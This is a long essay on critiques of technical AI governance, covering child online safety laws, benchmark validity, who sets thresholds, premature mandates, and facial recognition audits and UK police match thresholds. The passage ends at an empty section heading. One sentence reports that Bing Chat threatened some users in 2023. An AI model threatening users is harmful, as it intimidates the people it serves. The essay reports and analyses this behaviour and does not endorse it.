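# Techno-solutionist critiques of technical approaches to AI governance

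## Technical AI governance and the charge of techno-solutionism

Technical AI governance consists of technical analysis and tools that help people make and enforce rules and decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes tests of what an AI model can do, legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training, audits of companies and their software, hidden signals that identify machine-generated text, and checks on the location of exported chips. Several of these tools already appear in legislation. Critics call the approach techno-solutionist, meaning that it treats social or political problems as ones that a technical fix can solve. Defenders reply that enforcing a rule requires a way to tell whether a company has broken it.

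*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey with 33 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, is the standard account of the field. It defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical AI governance is the part that draws on mathematics, engineering, the physical sciences and neighboring fields. Work that makes AI systems safer or more capable falls outside the definition unless it also helps somebody govern them. The survey's closest parallel is finance, where specialized software already supports regulation and oversight.

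Reuel and colleagues see three uses for technical work on AI governance. First, it can identify where governments need to act. Someone who follows progress in AI video generation, for example, can better predict the risk from deepfakes (realistic fake footage of real people) and make the case for a response. Second, it can inform a choice between policies. Whether a legislature should require developers to register their models with an agency or only to disclose information about them may depend on technical details. Third, it can improve enforcement. If outsiders could test a model reliably just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, independent auditors could check more thoroughly whether a developer had met a safety requirement.

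Most of the survey catalogs problems that were unsolved when it was published. It sorts them by what a regulator or researcher would need to do (assess a system, get access to it, verify a claim about it or keep it secure) and by the part of AI concerned (data, computing hardware, models or products in use). The problems include verifying where a chip is located and what data a developer trained on. The survey calls many of the tools "hypothetical and speculative" and does not claim that anyone can build them.

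### From the technological fix to solutionism

The physicist Alvin Weinberg popularized the phrase "technological fix" in the 1960s and used it approvingly. He thought engineering could get around social problems, or at least shrink them, with little or no change in how people behave. For example, a car that protects its driver in a crash reduces deaths without making anyone drive better.

In the 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, used "solutionism" as a critical term for the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. The objection can hold even where the tool works, since people may have redefined the problem to suit the tool. Hill (2024), in *Do All Problems Have Technical Fixes?*, uses Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf's shorter definition, the belief that all problems have tractable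 technical fixes. Hill tried to reconstruct the reasoning that leads technology executives to this view, found no premise that supported it, and argues that the wish to promote the product comes first.

In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues applied the criticism to computer scientists who were trying to make algorithms fair. One of the traps they described was the "solutionism trap", the failure to consider that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology. Co-author danah boyd, a researcher on technology and society, later made a related charge against lawmakers.

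### When the law demands the fix

*Techno-legal Solutionism* (Angel and boyd, 2024) examines the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a social media bill that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced in the US Congress in February 2022. Angel and boyd use the term "techno-legal solutionism" for a law that orders companies to solve a social problem by technical design. The pattern could occur in any technology law.

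Their evidence is the bill's "duty of care". The December 2023 text requires platforms to take reasonable measures in their design and operation to prevent and mitigate listed harms to minors, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders, suicidal behavior, addiction-like use, bullying and sexual exploitation. Supporters compared this to laws requiring car manufacturers to install seatbelts. Angel and boyd reply that a seatbelt is a part manufacturers can install, while the duty of care requires an outcome. They liken it to requiring car companies to ensure that other people never distract a driver and that no accident ever happens.

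That comparison somewhat overstates the case, because the bill requires reasonable measures rather than success. But the bill does not define "reasonable" or give any agency the power to define it in binding rules. Until an advisory council makes recommendations, the platforms and the attorneys general would have to work out what the duty requires.

Angel and boyd contrast this with another bill, the Data Care Act, which would require companies to protect personal data from unauthorized access. A break-in happens inside a company's own system, whereas depression happens outside it, has many causes and is hard to measure. A platform cannot design its product to make classmates include a lonely child or to stop news of a natural disaster from causing anxiety. The science is also in dispute. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt hold that social media directly harms young people,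 while a panel of the US National Academies found its use associated with both good and bad outcomes and rejected the strong causal claims.

Somebody would still have to decide what counts as harm, and Angel and boyd expect that decision to be political. They report that LGBTQ+ groups fear hostile attorneys general would use the duty against material about gender and sexuality, or that companies would remove such material to avoid lawsuits. They also expect companies to make a show of safety while approaches with better evidence lose funding. The bill's defenders answer that the companies are able to protect children but unwilling, so a legal duty would at least make them try. Angel and boyd say no evidence supports this. Their own forecast is also untested, since the duty has never been in force.

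Congress remains divided over KOSA's duty of care. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass a package containing a version of KOSA without the duty, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version by voice vote on August 5, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The Senate bill keeps the duty, which the CT Mirror described as a requirement to "exercise reasonable care" in designing a platform. Hagen's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) reported that advocates were still pressing for passage at the start of October.

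In *Nerd Harder*, Reid, Neill and Ringel (2025) studied the child safety laws that US states enacted between 2022 and 2024. The title mocks the belief that technology companies could solve any problem if the law made them try harder. In a draft of the article, they counted 22 states with online privacy protections for children, 19 with age checks for adult content, 12 with age checks for social media and six with design codes.

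They find a "checklist fallacy" in laws that reduce safety to a set of product features. Florida's law, for example, lists infinite scrolling, push notifications, auto-playing video, live-streaming and personal interactive metrics. But people can use the same endless feed for idle browsing or serious study, and users who lose one feature often turn to another. The authors also consider age-verification laws a false promise, because these laws assume that harm depends mainly on age, that software can establish age reliably and that exclusion prevents the harm. They argue that in practice the checks either require identity documents, which reduces privacy, or are easy to fool, and that they may push teenagers toward less regulated sites. They use California's Age-Appropriate Design Code to illustrate the "design determinism myth", the belief that a platform's design directly determines how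 its users behave and feel.

*Nerd Harder* goes further than Angel and boyd, who criticize the duty to produce outcomes but treat explicit design requirements, such as limits on auto-play, as close to ordinary product safety law. Reid, Neill and Ringel count such design requirements as solutionism too. A legislator who accepted both arguments would conclude that companies cannot control the outcomes and can change the features without helping anyone, which leaves little to require by law.

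One way to avoid solutionism is to expect less of any single law. *We Need an Interventionist Mindset* (boyd, 2025) proposes that policymakers think like doctors, who treat a patient without being certain of the result, watch for side effects, check whether the treatment worked and then adjust it. boyd applies this to a popular proposal for AI, the "human in the loop", which places a person in a position to override the machine. Without the right skills, incentives and authority, that person may serve mainly to take the blame when something goes wrong. The medical model also depends on measurement, since a doctor who cannot tell whether the patient has improved has no basis for changing the treatment. On that point, boyd is closer to the builders of technical tools than one might expect from the term "solutionism".

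### The field's own disclaimers

Reuel and colleagues themselves reject techno-solutionism, citing Angel and boyd. They describe it as relying solely on technical fixes for complex, often value-laden social problems. The dangers they name include a lack of democratic oversight and new problems that need fixes of their own. They add that solving every open problem in their catalog would not solve AI governance. Some of the goals conflict. For example, giving many outsiders access to a model can make it harder to keep the model secure. Other problems may need mostly non-technical answers, such as giving the countries that AI affects a fair place in international decisions.

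They also warn that some of the tools are dual-use. A government could use monitoring mechanisms in advanced chips to see who is privately developing the largest models, but it could also use them to spy on individuals who use such chips for legitimate work. They argue only that progress on the technical problems would make governance more robust on balance, and they take no position on whether particular policies are desirable.

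The crudest form of the charge, that the field believes engineering can replace politics, therefore does not apply to this survey. But legislators can adopt a tool without heeding the caveats researchers attached to it. For example, Reuel and colleagues note that policymakers in several countries took an interest in watermarking AI-generated content while it was unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted. Whether the charge is fair depends largely on what happens to a tool once it becomes part of a law or an agency's routine.

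### Proxies, audits and error rates

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing a rule is about. A fairground ride with a minimum height uses height as a proxy for whether the safety bar will hold a child. The attendant needs only a painted line to check it, and the rule is usually right, though it will turn away some children who would have been safe. Some AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for danger. A measurement's validity is how well it captures the concept behind it.

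An audit is an examination of a system or a company against stated criteria. In a restaurant hygiene inspection, for example, the inspector works through a list, and the result can be only as good as the list and the inspector's access to the kitchen. If a restaurant inspects itself, as companies sometimes do with their AI systems, diners may reasonably trust the result less.

A test's detection rate is the share it flags of the cases that have the property it looks for, and its false-positive rate is the share it flags of the cases that don't. Suppose an airport scanner checks 1,000 bags, ten of which contain a knife. If it flags nine of those ten and 99 of the 990 harmless bags, its detection rate is 90 percent and its false-positive rate is 10 percent. The guards then open 108 bags and find nine knives. Because knives are rare, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, even though the scanner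 catches nearly every knife. A more sensitive setting might catch the tenth knife but lead to more searches of harmless bags.

Critics of technical AI governance make three main objections. The first, false precision, is that an exact figure suggests more knowledge than the measurement supports. The second, displacement, is that a technical tool moves a political or distributive choice to engineers, standards bodies or companies. The third, premature mandates, is that lawmakers require the use of tools that do not yet do what the law assumes.

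## Three objections to technical tools and the replies

### False precision

Most rules for AI concern properties that nobody can observe directly, such as safety or fairness, so tests have to measure a proxy. The resulting score does not show the assumption that links the proxy to the property, and people who use the score easily mistake it for the property itself. Once money or legal permission depends on the score, companies have a reason to improve it whether or not the property improves. Critics conclude that a rule based on such a score will look better founded than it is and may control the wrong thing.

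Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, set out the first part of this argument with particular care. They take from the social sciences the word "construct" for something people can only infer, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Connecting a construct to observable data always takes assumptions, and even measuring a person's height takes a few. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error:

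$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

The mean of many height readings approaches $h + b$, where $h$ is the true height and $b$ is the average error. If $b$ isn't zero, more readings only make the wrong answer look more certain. On dating websites, for example, people overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. A researcher with a million dating profiles could report the men's average height to a fraction of a millimeter and still be off by a centimeter.

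Errors of this kind can be hard to spot. Some US health care providers use software to choose which patients get extra help with complex illnesses. Much of it predicts each patient's future costs, assuming that the patients who need the most care cost the most. Jacobs and Wallach recount how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model and found that only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in their health. Black patients more often had poor access to care, and patients with poor access cost less than others with the same needs, so the model could have predicted costs perfectly and still been a bad measure of need.

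Critics now make the same complaint about AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to score and rank models. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or gave no definition at all, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on the same review, reports that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review shows that a regulator who reads a benchmark score often has no way to tell whether the benchmark is valid. It does not support Branford and Kraft's stronger conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, because a benchmark can be valid even if its designers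 never reported checking.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of tests for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, requires a comprehensive risk assessment for some general-purpose models, and existing benchmarks cannot supply the part covering these capabilities, however exact their scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that any regulator that approves systems based on scores must also examine what those scores are worth.

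The incentive part of the argument is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim at it. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from US employment law. Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators see strong evidence of discrimination if a company selects applicants from one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for another. An employer who hires 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women just passes. Regulators meant the ratio as a guideline for spotting discrimination, but some employers now enforce it strictly and overlook other kinds of discrimination. Something similar happens with AI benchmarks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company's team had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit" by using different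 models for different benchmarks.

Officials still keep asking for figures. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that they do so mainly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed strict rules for calculating the costs and benefits of dams and other works while rival agencies and hostile industries were attacking its projects. These rules protected the engineers against charges of favoritism. Critics of technical tools can point out that an official may well choose a number because it is easy to defend rather than because it is accurate. Defenders can reply that the rules also let the Corps' opponents dispute its calculations.

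Defenders of measurement add that other people can contest and correct a stated measure, which they can't do with an unstated judgment. Obermeyer's team could find the flaw in the health care software because it had a definite target, cost, which they could compare with the patients' health. If doctors had picked the patients by impression, the same disparity might have arisen without anybody finding the cause.

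Jacobs and Wallach want to improve measurement, and they describe several ways to test it. A researcher can ask whether a measure covers everything relevant to the construct, whether it agrees with other good measures of it, and whether it picks up something else. The researcher can also ask what the measure predicts and how people are affected when an institution uses it. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a measure can be good enough for one purpose and too weak for another. Technical researchers have accepted much of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that AI benchmarks and audits often have weak validity, including for abstract concepts such as deception, and calls for better metrology, the science of measurement.

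This reply works only where outsiders can see the measure and force a correction. Many US school districts score teachers by changes in their students' test results. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and teachers often had no way to contest such scores. The reply also somewhat understates how well human judgment can be checked. Judges give reasons, higher courts can reverse them, and statisticians can look for bias across thousands of unexplained decisions. The real advantage of a stated measure is that one correction fixes every case at once, but a mistake in the measure also affects every case.

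### Displacement

Somebody has to choose the cut-off for a pass-or-fail test. No measurement can show, for example, how many needless bag searches an airport should accept to find one more knife. Such choices distribute benefits and burdens, so in a democracy they should be made by the people affected or by officials who answer to them. But when governance relies on technical tools, the people who build or run the tools tend to make these choices. Critics conclude that governing this way takes political decisions away from the public, often without anyone having decided to do so.

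An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes this case in detail. Governments have drawn up long lists of what they want to protect, including rights, safety and democracy, but they largely leave AI companies to identify the risks, choose the remedies and judge how much remaining risk is acceptable. Public testing bodies have also moved toward relying on industry. When the US and UK government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, they mainly used benchmarks already standard in the industry. The essay calls this use of corporate methods in regulation "regulatory managerialism", a phrase borrowed from the scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman, and says the result often amounts to self-regulation.

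It also argues that a focus on models can miss the harm. After Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans, the response centered on a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The paper compares this to a regulator who tests an AI model thoroughly and ignores everything around it. Dobbe (2025) reaches a similar view in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, drawing on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how machines, people and organizations produce accidents together. On this view, a reliable model can still be unsafe, because safety also depends on the operators, the users and the institution that employs them.

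Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief from the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of a technical tool going wrong. In 2016, Congress made an app compulsory for home health aides paid by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The app tracks the aides' location and makes them log their activities. Software vendors promised efficiency and lawmakers wanted less fraud, but much of an aide's work does not divide into separate tasks, and the aides found the app intrusive, badly maintained and ill suited to the job. Chen and Metcalf think Congress should have first asked whether surveillance was appropriate at all. They give no figures for fraud or quality of care, so their account is better evidence of the burden on workers than of the policy's overall effect.

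In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Pi (2025) accuses AI safety research itself of solutionism. Many prominent model evaluators share funders with policy institutes that recommend evaluation as the main way to govern AI. Governments also consult experts privately. Pi prefers the approach of France, which gathered contributions from more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts around its 2025 AI summit, although most of the views were European or American. Shared funding is a good reason to check the evaluators' work, but it does not show that any particular test is wrong.

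Few of these critics reject technical work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls model evaluations necessary but insufficient, and Chen and Metcalf say much the same about correcting training data and finding vulnerabilities. The critics object to how much a government leaves to such work and to who controls it.

Abebe and colleagues also reject solutionism, but they think computing can help people argue about politics, partly by diagnosing problems. For example, computer scientists have measured how much worse some commercial face analysis systems performed on women and on people with darker skin, and these measurements gave campaigners evidence.

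Technical tools can also help by forcing people to say what they want. A law that tells social workers to act in the "best interests of the child" leaves the choice to each social worker. Software cannot run on that phrase, so somebody has to define it. Suppose a city can afford to subsidize only one family at risk of financial ruin. The subsidy could cut the Adams family's risk from 90 to 80 percent or the Brown family's from 50 to 10 percent. If the city wants as few ruined families as possible, it should help the Browns. If it wants to protect whoever is in the most danger, it should help the Adamses. Both policies fit the slogan "help families at risk". Abebe and colleagues cite research in which ranking households by two such goals sometimes produced exactly opposite orders.

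Researchers can also use computing to rebut a claim about what technology can do. Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. A simplified example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a program flags 80 percent of those later rearrested, and 80 percent of its flags are correct. It then wrongly flags 20 percent of the people who are not rearrested in the first group (100 of 500), but 5 percent in the second (40 of 800).

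| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrests | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| People with no later rearrest | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20 percent | 5 percent |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet an innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to get one. Unless its predictions are perfect, no algorithm can equalize all of these rates while the groups' rearrest rates differ, so a court has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Jacobs and Wallach see the COMPAS dispute as one about values and argue that conducting it in mathematical terms hid this choice from the people it affected. Explaining the same arithmetic to those people can make the choice visible to them.

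Rebuttals sometimes stop a project. Computing scholars told the US immigration agency that no algorithm could reliably judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", and the agency later dropped the plan. But Abebe and colleagues warn that critics who attack a surveillance tool only for being inaccurate invite its makers to come back with an accurate one.

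This only partly answers the question of who sets the threshold. Abebe and colleagues ask how much risk should count as "high", and they concede that having to decide does not make the decision transparent, accountable or inclusive. A formal model can make a choice visible, but it cannot give anyone the authority to make that choice, so a company could publish its cut-off with excellent reasons and still be the wrong body to choose it.

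Other fields keep measurement separate from the choice of a cut-off. Chemists can measure the alcohol in a driver's blood, but legislatures set the limit, which is 0.08 percent in most US states and 0.05 percent in Utah. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a similar arrangement for images of child sexual abuse. Experts at a US center independent of the companies judge which images are illegal, and many companies then use shared software to find copies.

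Some scholars hold that AI companies must manage the risks themselves because governments lack the expertise and resources. That is a good reason to let companies run the tests, but a weak reason to let them decide what counts as passing. The argument also overlooks public acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people may reject even a system that works if they cannot see who wrote its rules, why the rules bind them or how to have a decision reviewed.

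### Premature mandates

Lawmakers sometimes require what no existing tool can do. Companies then either break the law or do something that only looks like compliance, and the public may believe it has a protection that does not exist. Critics conclude that legislatures should wait until a tool works before requiring it, or write a different rule.

The main evidence for the gap comes from supporters of technical work. The position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) compared policy texts from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research in mid-2024 and found that many of the necessary techniques were underdeveloped or missing. The examples below come from that paper.

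| Text | Aim or requirement | Technical gap in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Data for high-risk systems should have suitable statistical properties, with attention to bias | No generally accepted way to define fairness in technical terms |
| EU AI Act | Developers must notify the European Commission of models above a training-compute threshold | No method to verify whether somebody is training a large model |
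| EU AI Act | Developers must evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | No tests at all for many kinds of risk |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | People should have a say in how others use data about them | Few ways to find out from outside what data went into a model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Agencies should identify and help develop ways to label and detect AI-generated content | Unmarked content hard to detect in any medium |
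| Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms | Services must stop the spread of "negative information" | No technique that reliably holds a system to chosen values |

These examples vary in how well they support the objection. The Blueprint was not binding. The executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed agencies to work on labeling methods, a sensible response to the lack of them. A developer can obey the notification rule today by counting its own computations, and the missing tool would only help to catch developers who stay silent. Regulators catch some of those by ordinary means, such as company records and whistleblowers. The duty to evaluate models refers to the state of the art, so the standard should rise as the tests improve. The Chinese rule has a different problem, because no engineering advance could settle which information is "negative". The bias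 requirement fits the objection best, because it seems to presuppose an agreed definition that does not exist.

Reuel, Soder and colleagues want more research on the missing tools and more technical experts in public institutions, rather than concluding that governments should hold back. They cite US figures, now rather old, in which fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs went to work for government and more than 65 percent joined companies.

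One reply to the objection is that a mandate can lead companies to develop a tool that does not yet exist. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in the exhaust of new cars by about 90 percent within roughly five years. No production car could meet the target at the time. The government postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Such a law gives companies a reason to pay for research they would otherwise leave to others.

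In that case, however, inspectors could measure the pollutants at the tailpipe, and engineers already had promising devices to develop. A mandate is riskier when nobody agrees on what success would look like. Companies will still produce something because the law requires it, but it may resemble the home care app, which Congress brought into wide use even though the app itself was the problem.

A second reply addresses the demand to wait for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands have often served to delay regulation, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Evidence about AI is also lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are harder to study than others. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when Bing Chat began to threaten some users in 2023. A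 record of success may also be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent might later use in court, so without a duty to keep records the evidence may never exist. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting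 incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States and the United Kingdom one each.

The tobacco comparison is less persuasive than the rest of the argument. Casper and colleagues place a recent letter against a California AI bill next to 1965 testimony on smoking, and the two do sound alike. But people can use a good argument for a bad cause, and someone who asks for evidence may simply want it. The two sides also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticize, ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. They too favor a registry and incident reports, though they don't give regulators a definite role.

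A rule classed as "process" can still be harmful or infeasible. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of an unnecessary registration practically negligible, but Reuel, Soder and colleagues list mandatory registration among the policies that, if badly designed, could burden research and favor large companies. The list of 15 measures also includes labeling AI-generated content with watermarks, metadata and notices. A rule that relies on watermarks can be premature because it needs a signal that survives and a detector that finds it. The argument for acting early is much stronger for incident reports and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology.

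### Four questions for each tool

The following sections apply these arguments to eight kinds of tool, and they put the same four questions to each.

1. Does the number measure what the rule is about? A precise figure for something else does not count, and neither does a test that leaves out much of the subject.
2. Who chose the cut-off? It may have been a legislature, a regulator, a standards body or the company under test, and the people affected may or may not have had a chance to object.
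3. Does the tool work in ordinary use? Laboratory results matter less than results with the people, files and equipment the tool will meet, including people who are trying to defeat it.
4. Can outsiders check it? They need enough access to repeat the measurement or find its errors, and somebody with the power to correct those errors has to answer them.

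## Accuracy tests of facial recognition

Defenders of measurement found their best early example in facial recognition. In 2018, "Gender Shades" showed that commercial software for analyzing faces made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and within months the companies it named had released more accurate versions. Critics answer that accurate software can still be used for surveillance, and that the work of improving it drew attention away from whether the police should have it at all.

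In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female. They first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard collection of test photos and 86.2 percent of another. A program can score well on such a collection while misclassifying many people in a small group. If darker-skinned women made up 5 percent of the photos and the program got a third of them wrong, those mistakes would add less than two percentage points to its overall error rate.

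Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection, better balanced by sex and skin type, from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They classified skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 percent, where random guessing would give 50 percent. For lighter-skinned men, the highest error rate was 0.8 percent.

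*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
| Microsoft | 20.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| IBM | 34.7 percent | 17.0 percent |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 percent |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 percent |

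The most plausible explanation for much of the difference between the named companies and Amazon and Kairos is that bad publicity made the named companies fix their products. If the whole industry had been improving that fast, Amazon and Kairos should have done better than they did. But the comparison is a fairly weak experiment, since it covers only five companies and has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. The named companies also knew how the researchers would test them, so some of their gain may not carry over to other photos.

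Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognizing them. This was a fair point about validity, because detectives want to identify the person in a photo. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology largely settled the matter in December 2019 by testing 189 programs on matching faces. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

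### Match thresholds

When the police search for a face, the software compares the photo they submit with every photo in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The match threshold is the lowest score that counts as a possible match. Suppose a shop camera films a thief, and the image scores 0.83 against the thief's custody photo and 0.78 against a stranger's. With a threshold of 0.75, the police get both names. With 0.80 they get only the thief's, and with 0.90 they get neither.

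The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures this trade-off for the Cognitec software that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for somebody in the database, but the software also returns a stranger whenever the person is not there.

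The next table applies the laboratory's rates to 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not in it.

| Match threshold | People found | People missed | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 prevents 299 false matches and loses eight correct ones, which seems worthwhile. Raising it further to 0.90 prevents the remaining 27 false matches but loses another 71 correct ones. As with the airport's bag searches, no measurement can determine which setting is best.

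### False matches by ethnic group

The average hides large differences between groups. These are the false-positive rates in searches for people who are not in the database.

| Match threshold | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
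| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Press reports highlighted the finding that Black women get almost 100 times as many false matches as white women. That ratio comes from the 0.80 row and is uncertain because the laboratory ran roughly 800 such searches with white women's photos, so a rate of 0.1 percent amounts to about one false match. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five to one, although the gap in percentage points is much wider. A large disparity is well established, but its size depends on the setting.

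A false match puts someone in the database at risk, rather than the person in the searched photo. Whoever looks similar, usually someone of the same sex and ethnic group, may become a suspect. A strict threshold protects these people but also affects ethnic groups unequally. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers, 91 percent of the white volunteers and 87 percent of the Black volunteers.

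The test was also easier than real use in some respects. Its photos were mostly sharp and well framed, while the police often have only a frame from a security camera. The real database holds about 19 million photos, more than 100 times as many as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### The dispute over the police setting

The police have already tried a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey describe the episode, using internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to raise the threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following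 month. According to its documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

Nobody has published how many of the missing matches were correct, so it is hard to know how much the police lost. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 kept more than nine in ten of the correct matches. If the same was true for police photos, most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person. Many of the leads may have been good if police photos are much worse than the laboratory's, but in that case the high detection rates measured in the laboratory are a poor guide to police work.

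The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, and the chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it is low. It states that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99 percent of searches for somebody in the database. In the laboratory's results, detection reaches that level only at thresholds of around 0.80 or below, where the ethnic disparity is plain. More recent figures also suggest a low threshold. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, reports the police inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match.

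Outsiders had little chance to object. The National Physical Laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office published it only in December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's frequent contact with the Home Office and the police. The choice of threshold is a clear case of displacement, except that the police made the political choice here, rather than the engineers.

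The Home Office relied on human checks instead of a stricter setting. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to examine every possible match and look for other evidence before anyone acts on it. At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined the system, and it reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, reports the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. Others acted without enough further checks, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. This is the problem boyd described with the "human in the loop".

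Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake, and inspectors found that forces did not always record their searches.

### Whether to use it at all

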